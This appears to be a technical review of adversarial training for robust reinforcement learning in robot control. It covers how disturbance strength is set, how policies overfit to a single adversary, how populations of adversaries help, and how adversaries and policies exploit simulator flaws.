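# Adversary overfitting and the tuning of disturbance strength in robust reinforcement learning

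## What is a disturbance adversary, and what sets its strength?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers who use it for robots mostly train in a simulator, because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. But the simulator never matches the real robot exactly. If the friction is slightly different, a part is heavier than in the simulator, or somebody bumps into the robot, a controller that worked in simulation can fail.

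One response is to train two programs together. The *protagonist*, which engineers will eventually deploy, has to learn the task despite interference from the *disturbance adversary*. The adversary pushes the robot, alters its commands, distorts its sensor readings or changes the physics, and it earns reward whenever the protagonist loses some.

The result of training depends heavily on the adversary's *disturbance strength*, which is how much harm it can do. Training against an adversary that is too weak achieves nothing. One that is too strong can make the task impossible, or produce an *over-conservative* policy, which gives up much of its ordinary performance to guard against disturbances that never occur. Another failure, *adversary overfitting*, has more to do with a lack of variety than with strength. The protagonist may adapt to the behavior of its one opponent, so that it does well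 against the adversary it trained with but badly against others under the same limits.

### From one learner to a game

The usual model of the undisturbed problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. In Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, the state is a list of 11 numbers (joint angles, velocities and so on), an action is a command to each of the three joint motors, and the reward is higher the faster the robot hops forward without falling.

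A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return R(π, P) under a single set of transition probabilities P, called the *nominal model*. This model is the undisturbed simulator or the best available estimate of the real system. The return discounts later rewards, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

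A *robust* MDP replaces the single P with a whole set of candidates, the *uncertainty set*. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, motivated this by pointing out that people estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and that the best policy for the estimate can do badly under small errors in it. His remedy is to score each policy by its worst case and pick the policy with the best score:

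max over π of min over P in the set of R(π, P).

Read as a contest, the decision maker commits to a policy, and then an adversary inspects it and picks the most damaging P. Iyengar showed that this breaks down into one-step problems if the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choices in another, a condition with the name *rectangularity*. The value V(s) of a state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

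where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions open to the adversary after action a in state s. For the sets that Iyengar considers, solving this costs only modestly more than solving the ordinary problem. But the condition has a price. For Hopper it would let the adversary make the torso heavy in mid-air and light on the ground, which no real robot does, and Iyengar himself says that such an adversary is not always appropriate.

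Exact calculation of this kind needs a manageable list of states, and Hopper's states are continuous, so robotics researchers tend to work with a *zero-sum game*. At every step, both players observe the state, the protagonist chooses motor commands, and the adversary chooses a disturbance. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Computing an equilibrium exactly is infeasible for a robot of any complexity, so both players have to learn by trial and error.

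### The training loop of RARL

Morimoto and Doya introduced such an adversary into reinforcement learning in 2005, borrowing the idea from H∞ control, which designs controllers for worst-case disturbances, according to the short history in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). Most later work builds on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using neural networks for both the agent and the adversary. They reasoned that an error in the model affects the robot much as an extra force would. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts much like an additional push against the direction of motion at the point of contact. They therefore had an adversary learn which pushes hurt the robot's performance,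 instead of listing every parameter that might be wrong.

The loop runs as follows:

1. Start both policies from random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both policies acting and collect a batch of trajectories. Update the protagonist to raise its return, treating the pushes as just another part of the environment. Do this N_μ times.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Collect new trajectories, and update the adversary to *lower* the protagonist's return. Do this N_ν times.
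4. Go back to step 2, for N_iter rounds in all.

While one player is frozen, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can train it. Pinto and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move a policy. Alternating between the players is a practical way to approximate a solution to the game, but it is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

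In Hopper, the adversary could apply a force to the foot in any direction within the plane of motion. It learned to push horizontally against the robot while the foot was in the air, and to push upward while the foot was on the ground, which reduced friction.

The 2017 experiments covered five simulated tasks, with 50 policies per task trained from different random starts and plain TRPO as the baseline. On the four harder tasks, the average RARL policy earned more reward than the average baseline policy, even with no disturbance. The best policies differed less. RARL's best was ahead on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner (5,444 against 5,093), and Walker2d, a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly behind on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). When Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction, the RARL policies held up better in most combinations.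 They also did better against a *fresh adversary*, one trained from scratch against the finished, frozen protagonist.

Later results are more mixed. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RARL with a different learning algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart. Under the strongest test push, RARL's average cost (lower is better) was 28.48, almost the same as the 28.76 for training with no adversary. For the least favourable combination of masses, RARL did somewhat worse, at 21.85 against 19.40.

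Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, found a clearer benefit, but only after longer training. Their adversary perturbed the aerodynamic coefficients of a small simulated aircraft, and they compared it with training on random perturbations under the same limits. After 500 rounds, adversarial training gave a mean path error of 4.21 m, versus 4.94 m for random perturbations. After 100 rounds, it was the worst method they tried, at 5.83 m versus 4.76 m, probably because the controller had not converged while the adversary kept changing.

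Pinto and colleagues warned that the protagonist could overfit to the particular actions of a fixed adversary, so they train the adversary throughout. They also warned that the size of the force matters. With zero force, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as the available force grows, training concentrates on worse outcomes. Very large forces bias the sample of experience so heavily that learning becomes unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task.

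### The controls on strength

The simplest way to control an adversary's strength is to bound its force. Lee and Lee let their adversary push the pole sideways with a force between −2.5 and 2.5 in the simulator's units. Marquis and colleagues took their bounds from flight data and limited both the size of each perturbation and how much it could change from one time step to the next. Without the second limit, an adversary could switch an aerodynamic coefficient from one extreme to the other 25 times a second, which doesn't happen in real air. A hard limit like these is called the adversary's *budget*, and it may apply to each step or to a whole episode.

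A different approach gives the adversary access to the robot's own motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions, both with a single parameter α between 0 and 1. Here, a is the protagonist's action and b is the adversary's.

- In the *probabilistic action robust MDP* (PR-MDP), the robot executes a with probability 1 − α and b with probability α. The adversary occasionally takes over completely.
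- In the *noisy action robust MDP* (NR-MDP), the robot always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb. The adversary always has a hand on the controls, but a light one.

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the protagonist chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. In the NR-MDP, the motor receives 0.8 at every step. In the PR-MDP, it receives 1 about nine times in ten and −1 the rest of the time. The average is 0.8 in both cases, but the disturbances are very different. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden shove and the NR-MDP to a constant opposing force, such as the drag of a robot that is heavier than expected. A PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the protagonist in an NR-MDP may need to randomise. In either version, too large an α leaves the protagonist with too little control to do its task.

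In a robust MDP, the corresponding control is the *radius* of the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common construction, in which the adversary may pick any next-state distribution within distance δ of the nominal one. The distance can be measured in several ways, such as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate, or total variation. With total variation, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move up to a tenth of the probability from good next states to bad ones. Iyengar takes the sets from statistical confidence regions, so the amount of data and the designer's desired confidence level determine the radius.

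Tessler and colleagues proved that the PR-MDP is a robust MDP. Giving the adversary control with probability α mixes the nominal dynamics, with weight 1 − α, and dynamics that the adversary selects, with weight α. An α of 0.1 therefore also moves at most a tenth of the probability, but the adversary can only produce outcomes that some motor command could have produced, so no choice of α can represent a gust of wind whose effect the motors could not imitate.

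The designer can subtract a penalty from the adversary's reward for each disturbance instead of setting a hard limit. The *penalty weight* scales this penalty, so, unlike with the other controls, a higher value makes the adversary weaker. An earlier method by Lee and Lee penalizes the square of the force and adjusts the weight during training. Because a penalty doesn't cap the disturbance, the adversary can still use a very large push if it does enough damage to outweigh the penalty.

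The adversary's strength also depends on how much it learns, which is controlled by the ratio of adversary updates to protagonist updates (N_ν to N_μ in RARL). Tessler and colleagues settled on ten protagonist updates for each adversary update in the PR-MDP and one for one in the NR-MDP. Performance dropped when they reversed the balance in the adversary's favour, even though, under their theory for the PR-MDP, the order of optimisation should make no difference. The protagonist also received fewer updates in that experiment, so it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the stronger adversary.

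The other factor that sets the adversary's strength is how random its policy is. The policy assigns a probability to each possible disturbance, and a designer can force it to keep those probabilities spread out. Without this requirement, training drives the adversary towards whichever disturbance does the most damage. If the probabilities are spread evenly, the adversary just adds random noise within its budget.

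### Budget and competence

An adversary's *budget* is what it may do, and its *competence* is how well it does it. Pinto and colleagues' adversary for the pole-and-cart task illustrates the difference. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the trained adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. The more obvious attack, a push against the direction of travel, would use the same budget, but the protagonist could recover from it by slowing the cart.

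The size of this effect is easiest to see in experiments on sensor readings, where an adversary may shift each number the robot observes by at most ε without changing the robot's true state. Once the protagonist is frozen, finding the most harmful adversary is itself an MDP, because the frozen policy becomes part of the environment and the reward changes sign. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses standard reinforcement learning to search for that adversary. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the search more efficient by having a learner choose the direction in which to steer the robot's behaviour and a separate calculation find the sensor distortion that steers it that way.

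The table shows average returns for policies that had no robust training. All adversaries in a row have the same ε. The "greedy" adversary distorts the readings to change the robot's current action as much as possible, regardless of the effect on later steps.

| Task | ε | Undisturbed | Random noise | Greedy | Learned, Zhang and colleagues | Learned, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
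| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

For Ant, random noise reduces the return by about 7%, while a learned adversary allowed the same disturbances makes the robot go in the wrong direction. This is partly because a learned adversary can plan. Sun and colleagues explain that a short-sighted adversary only spoils the best action at the current step, while the strongest one can lead its victim towards a trap several steps ahead. But a learned adversary can still be weak. Sun and colleagues trained their own adversary and Zhang and colleagues' on the video game Pong, where the observations are images, for the same number of steps and with the same tiny budget. The undisturbed player scored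 21, the maximum. It still scored 20 against Zhang and colleagues' adversary, but −21, the minimum, against Sun and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' method, which searches for an attack directly, had failed to find one that the budget allowed.

The gap between random and learned perturbations can be much smaller when the adversary acts on the physics. In the aircraft study by Marquis and colleagues, switching from random to learned perturbations raised mean path error by about a fifth, from 2.29 m to 2.77 m for a fully trained controller and from 4.98 m to 5.96 m for a conventionally designed one. The increase may have been this small because little more harm was possible within the perturbation bounds, or because the adversary failed to find it. We can't tell which from the error figures alone.

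This ambiguity does not arise in a small robust MDP, where the calculation finds the exact minimum over the uncertainty set, so the radius fixes the strength. With a learned adversary, a force bound, an α or a radius only limits how much harm is possible. The update ratio and the randomness affect how much of that harm the protagonist meets in training. A penalty weight has some of both effects, since it changes which disturbances are worth learning. The adversary's competence also changes during training while its budget stays fixed. An adversary with few updates may still apply pushes that worked against an earlier version of the protagonist. Lee and Lee note that a RARL adversary can also converge faster than the protagonist, and its disturbances then become too aggressive for stable learning.

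## How does a policy overfit to the adversary it trained with?

During its turns in RARL's training loop, the protagonist learns whatever earns the most return against the frozen adversary's pushes, which game theorists call a *best response*. A best response to one adversary can do very badly against another, and the protagonist's reward doesn't discourage this because the protagonist never trains against the other adversary.

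### Leaning into the wind

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with a robot that has to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. Suppose the robot has to choose its posture before it can feel the wind, with payoffs invented here for illustration. Leaning into the wind earns 10, leaning the wrong way makes the robot fall over and earns 0, and bracing with a slow, careful gait earns 7 whichever way the wind blows.

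| Policy | North wind | South wind | Worst case | Average over an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Brace | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the adversary always applies wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north. Its worst-case reward is 0, although another policy would have a worst case of 7. The problem doesn't show in the training curve, because the fragile policy earns 10 against the adversary it trained with, while the robust one would earn only 7.

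Letting the adversary keep learning doesn't help much. Once the robot leans north, the adversary switches to a south wind and the return drops to 0. The robot then learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. The robot never learns to brace, because bracing is not the best response to any steady wind.

Bracing is the best response only when the wind is unpredictable. If the wind blows from the north with probability p, leaning north earns 10p on average and leaning south earns 10(1 − p), so bracing is better than either when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. With an even mix, bracing earns 7, compared with an average of 5 for leaning either way. The robust policy in this game is simply to brace every time, but the robot will find it only if the adversary randomises.

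### Why a noisy adversary is not enough

Most adversaries in continuous control are partly random. At each step, the adversary's network outputs a mean force and a spread, and the program draws the force from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and spread. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that this is the wrong kind of randomness. If the spread is small, the wind is predictable and the robot leans against it. If the mean is zero and the spread is large, the force is redrawn at every step, so gusts from opposite sides mostly cancel.

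Random pushes largely cancel out over an episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each step a coin toss decides whether a push of size 1 comes from the north or the south. The pushes will typically add up to about 10 in one direction, whereas a steady wind of the same size adds up to 100. A Gaussian also has its highest density at its mean, so when the mean is zero, weak pushes are the most common. Training on such pushes doesn't prepare the robot for a strong wind that blows from one direction, either north or south, for a whole episode.

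The adversary could do that only if it tossed the coin once, at the start of the episode, and kept the result, so that it randomised over policies instead of individual actions. A single network might be able to do this if it received a random number as an extra input. Vinitsky and colleagues raise the idea but leave it as an open question.

Their own remedy, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), is to train several adversaries side by side. Each episode uses one adversary, picked at random, from start to finish. The protagonist learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in. In the wind example, two adversaries with opposite winds would be enough to make the robot brace. Three would also be enough, since leaning with a two-to-one majority yields only 6.7 on average. But RAP does not force the adversaries to disagree. It relies on different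 random starting weights and noise in the updates to separate them, and on the expectation that once the protagonist overfits to one adversary, another will do better by acting differently.

A protagonist with a memory could avoid part of this problem by inferring how the adversary was pushing it and compensating. The protagonists in these experiments observed only the current state and their own previous action, so they had little chance of working out which adversary they were facing.

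A protagonist can also specialise in one size of disturbance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained at a fixed attack radius were less robust across a wide range of disturbance sizes than policies trained with a radius that adapts to the situation.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

A direct way to check for overfitting is to test the protagonist from one training run against the adversary from another. If the runs differ only in their random seed, both adversaries have the same budget and amount of training. A much lower return against the new adversary than against the original must then come from what the protagonist learned about the adversary it trained with.

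Vinitsky and colleagues ran this test with a variant of Tessler and colleagues' NR-MDP that adds the adversary's command to the protagonist's. The protagonist could command each motor between −1 and 1, and the adversary could add up to 0.25 in either direction. With one adversary per run, every protagonist did well against its own adversary and far worse against an adversary from any other seed. With three adversaries per run, the protagonists generally held up against adversaries from other seeds too.

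The three-adversary runs may simply have produced weaker adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues concede. Each result in that condition is also an average over three adversaries, which could hide one that does serious damage. And an adversary from another run has never trained against the protagonist it meets, so it is easier to withstand than a new one trained against that protagonist. The single-adversary failures are therefore more informative than the three-adversary successes.

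To rule out the first explanation, Vinitsky and colleagues tested the same policies, with no adversary present, on robots whose physics had changed. The validation set was a grid of torso masses and friction levels, and they also used this set to choose training settings. The test set had eight new combinations, with high friction on some surfaces and low friction on the rest. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. The last column is for *domain randomisation*, which uses no adversary and instead draws a random mass and friction for each training episode, here from the validation ranges.

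| Robot and test | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
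| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On Hopper's validation set, training against one adversary gave a slightly lower return than training against none (1,094 versus 1,182), while training against three nearly doubled the return. This conflicts with the benefit that Pinto and colleagues reported for a single adversary in 2017. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto and colleagues chose by hand which parts of the body their adversary could push. On Hopper's test set, however, the single adversary nearly doubled the return.

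Most of the evidence for training with a population of adversaries comes from Hopper. For Ant, the number of adversaries hardly mattered, and five did no better than one on the test set. For HalfCheetah, five adversaries beat one by around 13% on both sets, but returns on most individual tests varied by more than 1,000 points, which is more than the gain.

Hopper's average also combines very different test results. On five of the eight tests, the return rose from about 1,150 with one adversary to about 2,200 with three. On the other three, it was about 500 with one adversary and 600 with three, compared with about 560 for no adversary and nearly 1,700 for domain randomisation. A likely reason is that no extra motor command can imitate the friction patterns in those three tests. If so, adding more adversaries of the same kind won't give the robot practice against them.

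### The cost of more adversaries

More adversaries are not always better. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven on Hopper, the most their computers' memory allowed. Test return increased up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. They kept the total number of simulated steps constant, so each adversary in a larger population got less practice. In a training batch of 100,000 steps, a single adversary learns from all of them, but each of eleven learns from only about 9,000. The protagonist may then learn to exploit badly trained opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues expected this effect but say they have not definitively shown that it caused the decline.

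They also say they don't know why populations help. Populations may help because they approximate the randomising adversary needed in the wind example, or because several random starts make it more likely that at least one adversary turns out strong. The swap test can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the original problem was a poorly trained adversary more than a predictable one, and the extra computation might be better used to train one adversary well.

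A driving experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback more clearly. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, started with a car-following policy that had learned by imitating an expert driver. The adversary drove the car in front and tried to cause a collision, but its speed and braking were limited in ways meant to keep every collision avoidable. After training, they froze each policy and trained five new adversaries against it, for 2,500 episodes each. The table gives the average number of collisions. In the third column, the fixed total of 2,500 training episodes is divided by the number of adversaries.

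| Training of the following car | Collisions with new adversaries | Training episodes per adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 800 | none |
| 1 adversary, fixed | 2,490 | 2,500 |
| 1 adversary, learning | 1,150 | 2,500 |
| 5 adversaries, learning | 456 | 500 |
| 10 adversaries, learning | 224 | 250 |
| 25 adversaries, learning | 78 | 100 |
| 50 adversaries, learning | 320 | 50 |

When Kuutti and colleagues trained a car against one fixed adversary, new adversaries could cause a collision almost every time. The car also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, where the original policy had never crashed. Letting the adversary learn helped a lot, but the trained policy was still easier to attack than the original. The paper suggests that a lone adversary can get stuck repeating one strategy, or adapt too slowly as the protagonist improves. With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90% from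 the original level. With 50, they rose again, perhaps because 50 episodes with each adversary were too few for the protagonist to learn to counter it.

Retraining penalized every policy in that table for departing from the original policy's actions. Without the penalty, the policy trained against the fixed adversary had no collisions, but only because it kept the car an average of 585 metres behind the one in front. A protagonist can therefore pass a test with new adversaries by becoming useless at its ordinary task, so the result means little without a check of ordinary performance.

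*DiffFP* (2025), on learning in competitive games, describes a similar trade-off for populations of policies in general. Training a population takes more computation, each added policy helps less as the population grows, and a limited training budget leaves many of the policies under-trained.

### Repairing one weakness at a time

An obvious way to fix a protagonist's weakness is to train it against the adversary that exposed the weakness. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between two simulated humanoid robots. The adversary controlled the opposing robot and could affect the victim only by moving its own body. The victims had already trained by *self-play*, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps.

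In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. The sight of it lying contorted on the ground made the runner fall over without being touched. A runner that could not see its opponent's position beat the new blocker 99% of the time, but lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time.

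They then retrained the runner against this adversary, which reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary tripped the runner by lying on the ground. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this change of method as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, since confusing it no longer worked. This is reasonable, but the runner still lost most of its games.

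Retraining only against the adversary also made the runner forget how to play against the ordinary blocker. Splitting the episodes evenly between the two opponents reduced the forgetting, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

One round of repair may be too few. Earlier researchers had found that an otherwise weak adversary could beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, with a "cyclic attack", in which KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to detect that it is about to lose it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of repair. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

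With a modest amount of search before each move, the final program could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games. It also used a cyclic attack, but with a different arrangement of stones. To a human player, the variants are nearly the same and equally easy to defend against. The program had learned to handle the arrangements it trained against, but it had learned much less about the weakness they had in common. It was still harder to beat than the original program when it searched for longer.

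*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in the video game StarCraft II, where a defence based on adversarial retraining failed once the attackers retrained under changed conditions.

An opponent in Go or a humanoid game has far more freedom than a disturbance adversary that can only add a small push, so these results probably overstate the problem for robots. Gleave and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their attack did much worse in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers about its opponent's joints, than in the humanoid version, where it observes 24. In the driving experiment, the lead car controls only its acceleration, and 25 adversaries seem to have covered most of what a new one could do. It's less clear how many adversaries a humanoid would need.

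### Tests from 2026

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran a much larger test on adversaries that distort sensor readings. They attacked each finished policy with 2,328 learned adversaries, trained with many settings. Policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which alternates between training the protagonist and training a single learned adversary, scored 5,401 on HalfCheetah when undisturbed and 343 against the strongest attacker. On Walker2d, the score fell from 6,132 to 222. A simpler defence uses no learned adversary and penalises the policy for changing its actions when the readings change slightly. With that defence, the score on HalfCheetah fell only from 4,903 to 3,796, although it did badly on Walker2d too.

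Andam and colleagues don't report how well these policies did against the adversaries they had trained with, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to overfitting and how much to general fragility. They do show that the attacker settings that work best against one defence are mostly different from the best settings against another. This is a reason to be cautious about the swap test, because an adversary trained against one protagonist may look harmless against another with a different weakness.

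Training with a single adversary doesn't always end in collapse. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) froze the finished protagonists and kept optimising an adversary against them. On a pole-balancing task, RARL still scored 497.8, almost the same as the 498.5 that an ordinary policy earned with no adversary. On a walking task, the figures were 258 and 261. Either these protagonists were robust, or the extra training failed to find a strong attack.

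Evidence from 2026 on training against populations of adversaries is mixed. In a neighbouring field, *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) compared detectors of online influence campaigns by training new evaders against each one. In the worst case, the evaders escaped a detector with no adversarial training 81% of the time, compared with 64% for one trained against a single type of evader and 37% for one trained against a varied population in random order.

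But Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, found the opposite for a simulated pair of wind turbines, where the adversary falsified the sensor readings. They compared training against only the newest adversary with training against a "zoo" of all the earlier ones. The best controller overall came from training against only the newest adversary. In its worst case, it produced 8% more power than a simple baseline strategy, while other controllers in the comparison produced 32% and 39% less than the baseline in their worst cases.

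That result is limited because Quick and colleagues did not train a fresh adversary against the winning controller. During training, the newest adversary usually beat the controller it had just trained against, so a fresh one might well have beaten the winner too. Instead, they picked the best controller from each method by its average score against that method's own adversaries, then tested these against the strongest adversary from each method in five wind conditions. The method was also erratic from round to round. The controller from the sixth round had lost the ability to handle ordinary sensor noise, and the one from the ninth had lost the ability to work with accurate sensors.

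## When do the adversary and the policy exploit the simulator?

A protagonist can also overfit to the simulator. If a trick works only because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong, training will still reward it, and the robot will look more robust than it is. The adversary can exploit the same errors. It may earn its reward with disturbances that no real robot will meet, and the protagonist then learns to resist those instead of realistic ones.

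### Physics that only the simulator has

In a well-known example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Hopper and the other standard tasks. The hiders found that they could run away forever, which the researchers had to patch. The published game deducts 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. Later, the seekers learned to get past the hiders' walls by "surfing" on top of a box. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, this worked because the players could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground.

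Disturbance adversaries can often apply forces like this that have no physical source. In Hopper, the adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained pushed up on the foot to reduce friction. Unlike a slippery floor, an upward push also lifts some of the robot's weight, and a protagonist could in principle learn to use that lift.

Errors in a simulator's contact physics can cause a policy to fail on a real robot. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), researchers planted false collision shapes in a simulator, which uses these shapes to decide when two objects touch. In 360 trials on a real robot arm, they compared policies trained with and without the false shapes, and the flaw caused failures with all three test objects. The flaw was deliberate and the study used no disturbance adversary, but developers also encounter accidental flaws. *AGILE* (2026), on training humanoid robots, lists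 the main failures during development as errors in modelling motors and contact, and policies whose motions were too aggressive for real motors to follow.

### When falling over ends the penalties

Simulators usually end the episode when a robot falls. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* that this rule can stop a zero-sum adversary from trying to make the robot fall. They tried to train one to topple a simulated four-legged robot, but it never learned to do so.

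The robot's reward included penalties, such as one for high motor torque, which stopped when it fell. Suppose a badly disturbed robot receives −0.5 per step and has 200 steps left (these numbers are invented). Ignoring discounting, the adversary earns 100 by keeping the robot on its feet and 0 by toppling it. The adversary therefore makes the robot walk badly but keeps it upright. The protagonist, however, does best by falling immediately once every step brings a negative reward.

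Shi and colleagues fixed the adversary's side of this problem by penalizing it for every step the robot survived, with extra rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. This adversary toppled the robot, but when they removed only the survival penalty, it again failed to do so.

### Cancelling the adversary at the action limit

Simulators also limit motor commands, usually by *clipping* them, so that any command above 1 becomes 1 and any below −1 becomes −1. Vinitsky and colleagues point out in an appendix that when the adversary adds its command b to the protagonist's command a, clipping the sum gives the protagonist a way to cancel the adversary. The table shows examples using their limits of ±1 for the protagonist and ±0.25 for the adversary.

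| Protagonist | Adversary | Result if the simulator clips the sum | Result if it clips each command separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the protagonist keeps its command at 1, the adversary cannot push the sum higher, because the sum is capped at 1. The adversary can still push it lower, so this defence is only partial. Compared with a command of 0, staying at 1 halves the range of results the adversary can produce, from 0.5 wide (−0.25 to 0.25) to 0.25 wide (0.75 to 1). But training may still reward the protagonist for staying at the limit, even if the task calls for a gentler command.

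Vinitsky and colleagues clip the two commands separately, so the adversary always has an effect. The total can then reach 1.25, which is more than the motor could produce by itself. This makes more sense if the adversary represents an outside force, such as wind, than if it represents an error in the command, because a real motor already at full power can't respond to a larger command.

The blend that Tessler and colleagues use in the NR-MDP doesn't have this problem. With α = 0.1, the adversary can move the combined action between 0.8 and 1 when the protagonist chooses 1, and between −0.1 and 0.1 when the protagonist chooses 0. The range is 0.2 wide in both cases, so the protagonist gains nothing by staying at the limit.

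### Are extreme actions a sign of robustness?

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that policies that often stay at the action limit are harder to attack. They trained 20 policies from different random seeds to drive a simulated car to a goal. The adversary added its own commands to steer the car somewhere else. The more often a policy gave commands at the limits, exactly −1 or 1, the less reward the adversary earned against it.

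They then trained five vulnerable policies further, each against its adversary. Three of the five learned to resist and gave many more extreme commands than before. New adversaries also had trouble attacking these three. On average, the adversary reached its goal 6.0 times per episode after this training, down from 10.8, while the vehicle reached its goal 5.7 times, up from 1.0. With no attack, the vehicle's successes fell from 11.5 to 9.4. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drones, still describes this kind of adversarial fine-tuning as only a partial defence.

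Whether this is robustness or an artefact depends on where the disturbance enters. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues write the executed command as the sum of the two commands and don't mention clipping. If the simulator clips the sum, some of the improvement comes from the cancelling trick. The trick would also work on a real vehicle against an attacker who corrupts the commands, but not against a slope or a strong wind, which act from outside the motor. Attacking the same policies under both kinds of clipping would show how much the improvement depends on the trick. Without that test, the result is mainly evidence of robustness to corrupted commands. The researchers also acknowledge that constant switching between extremes wears out real machinery.

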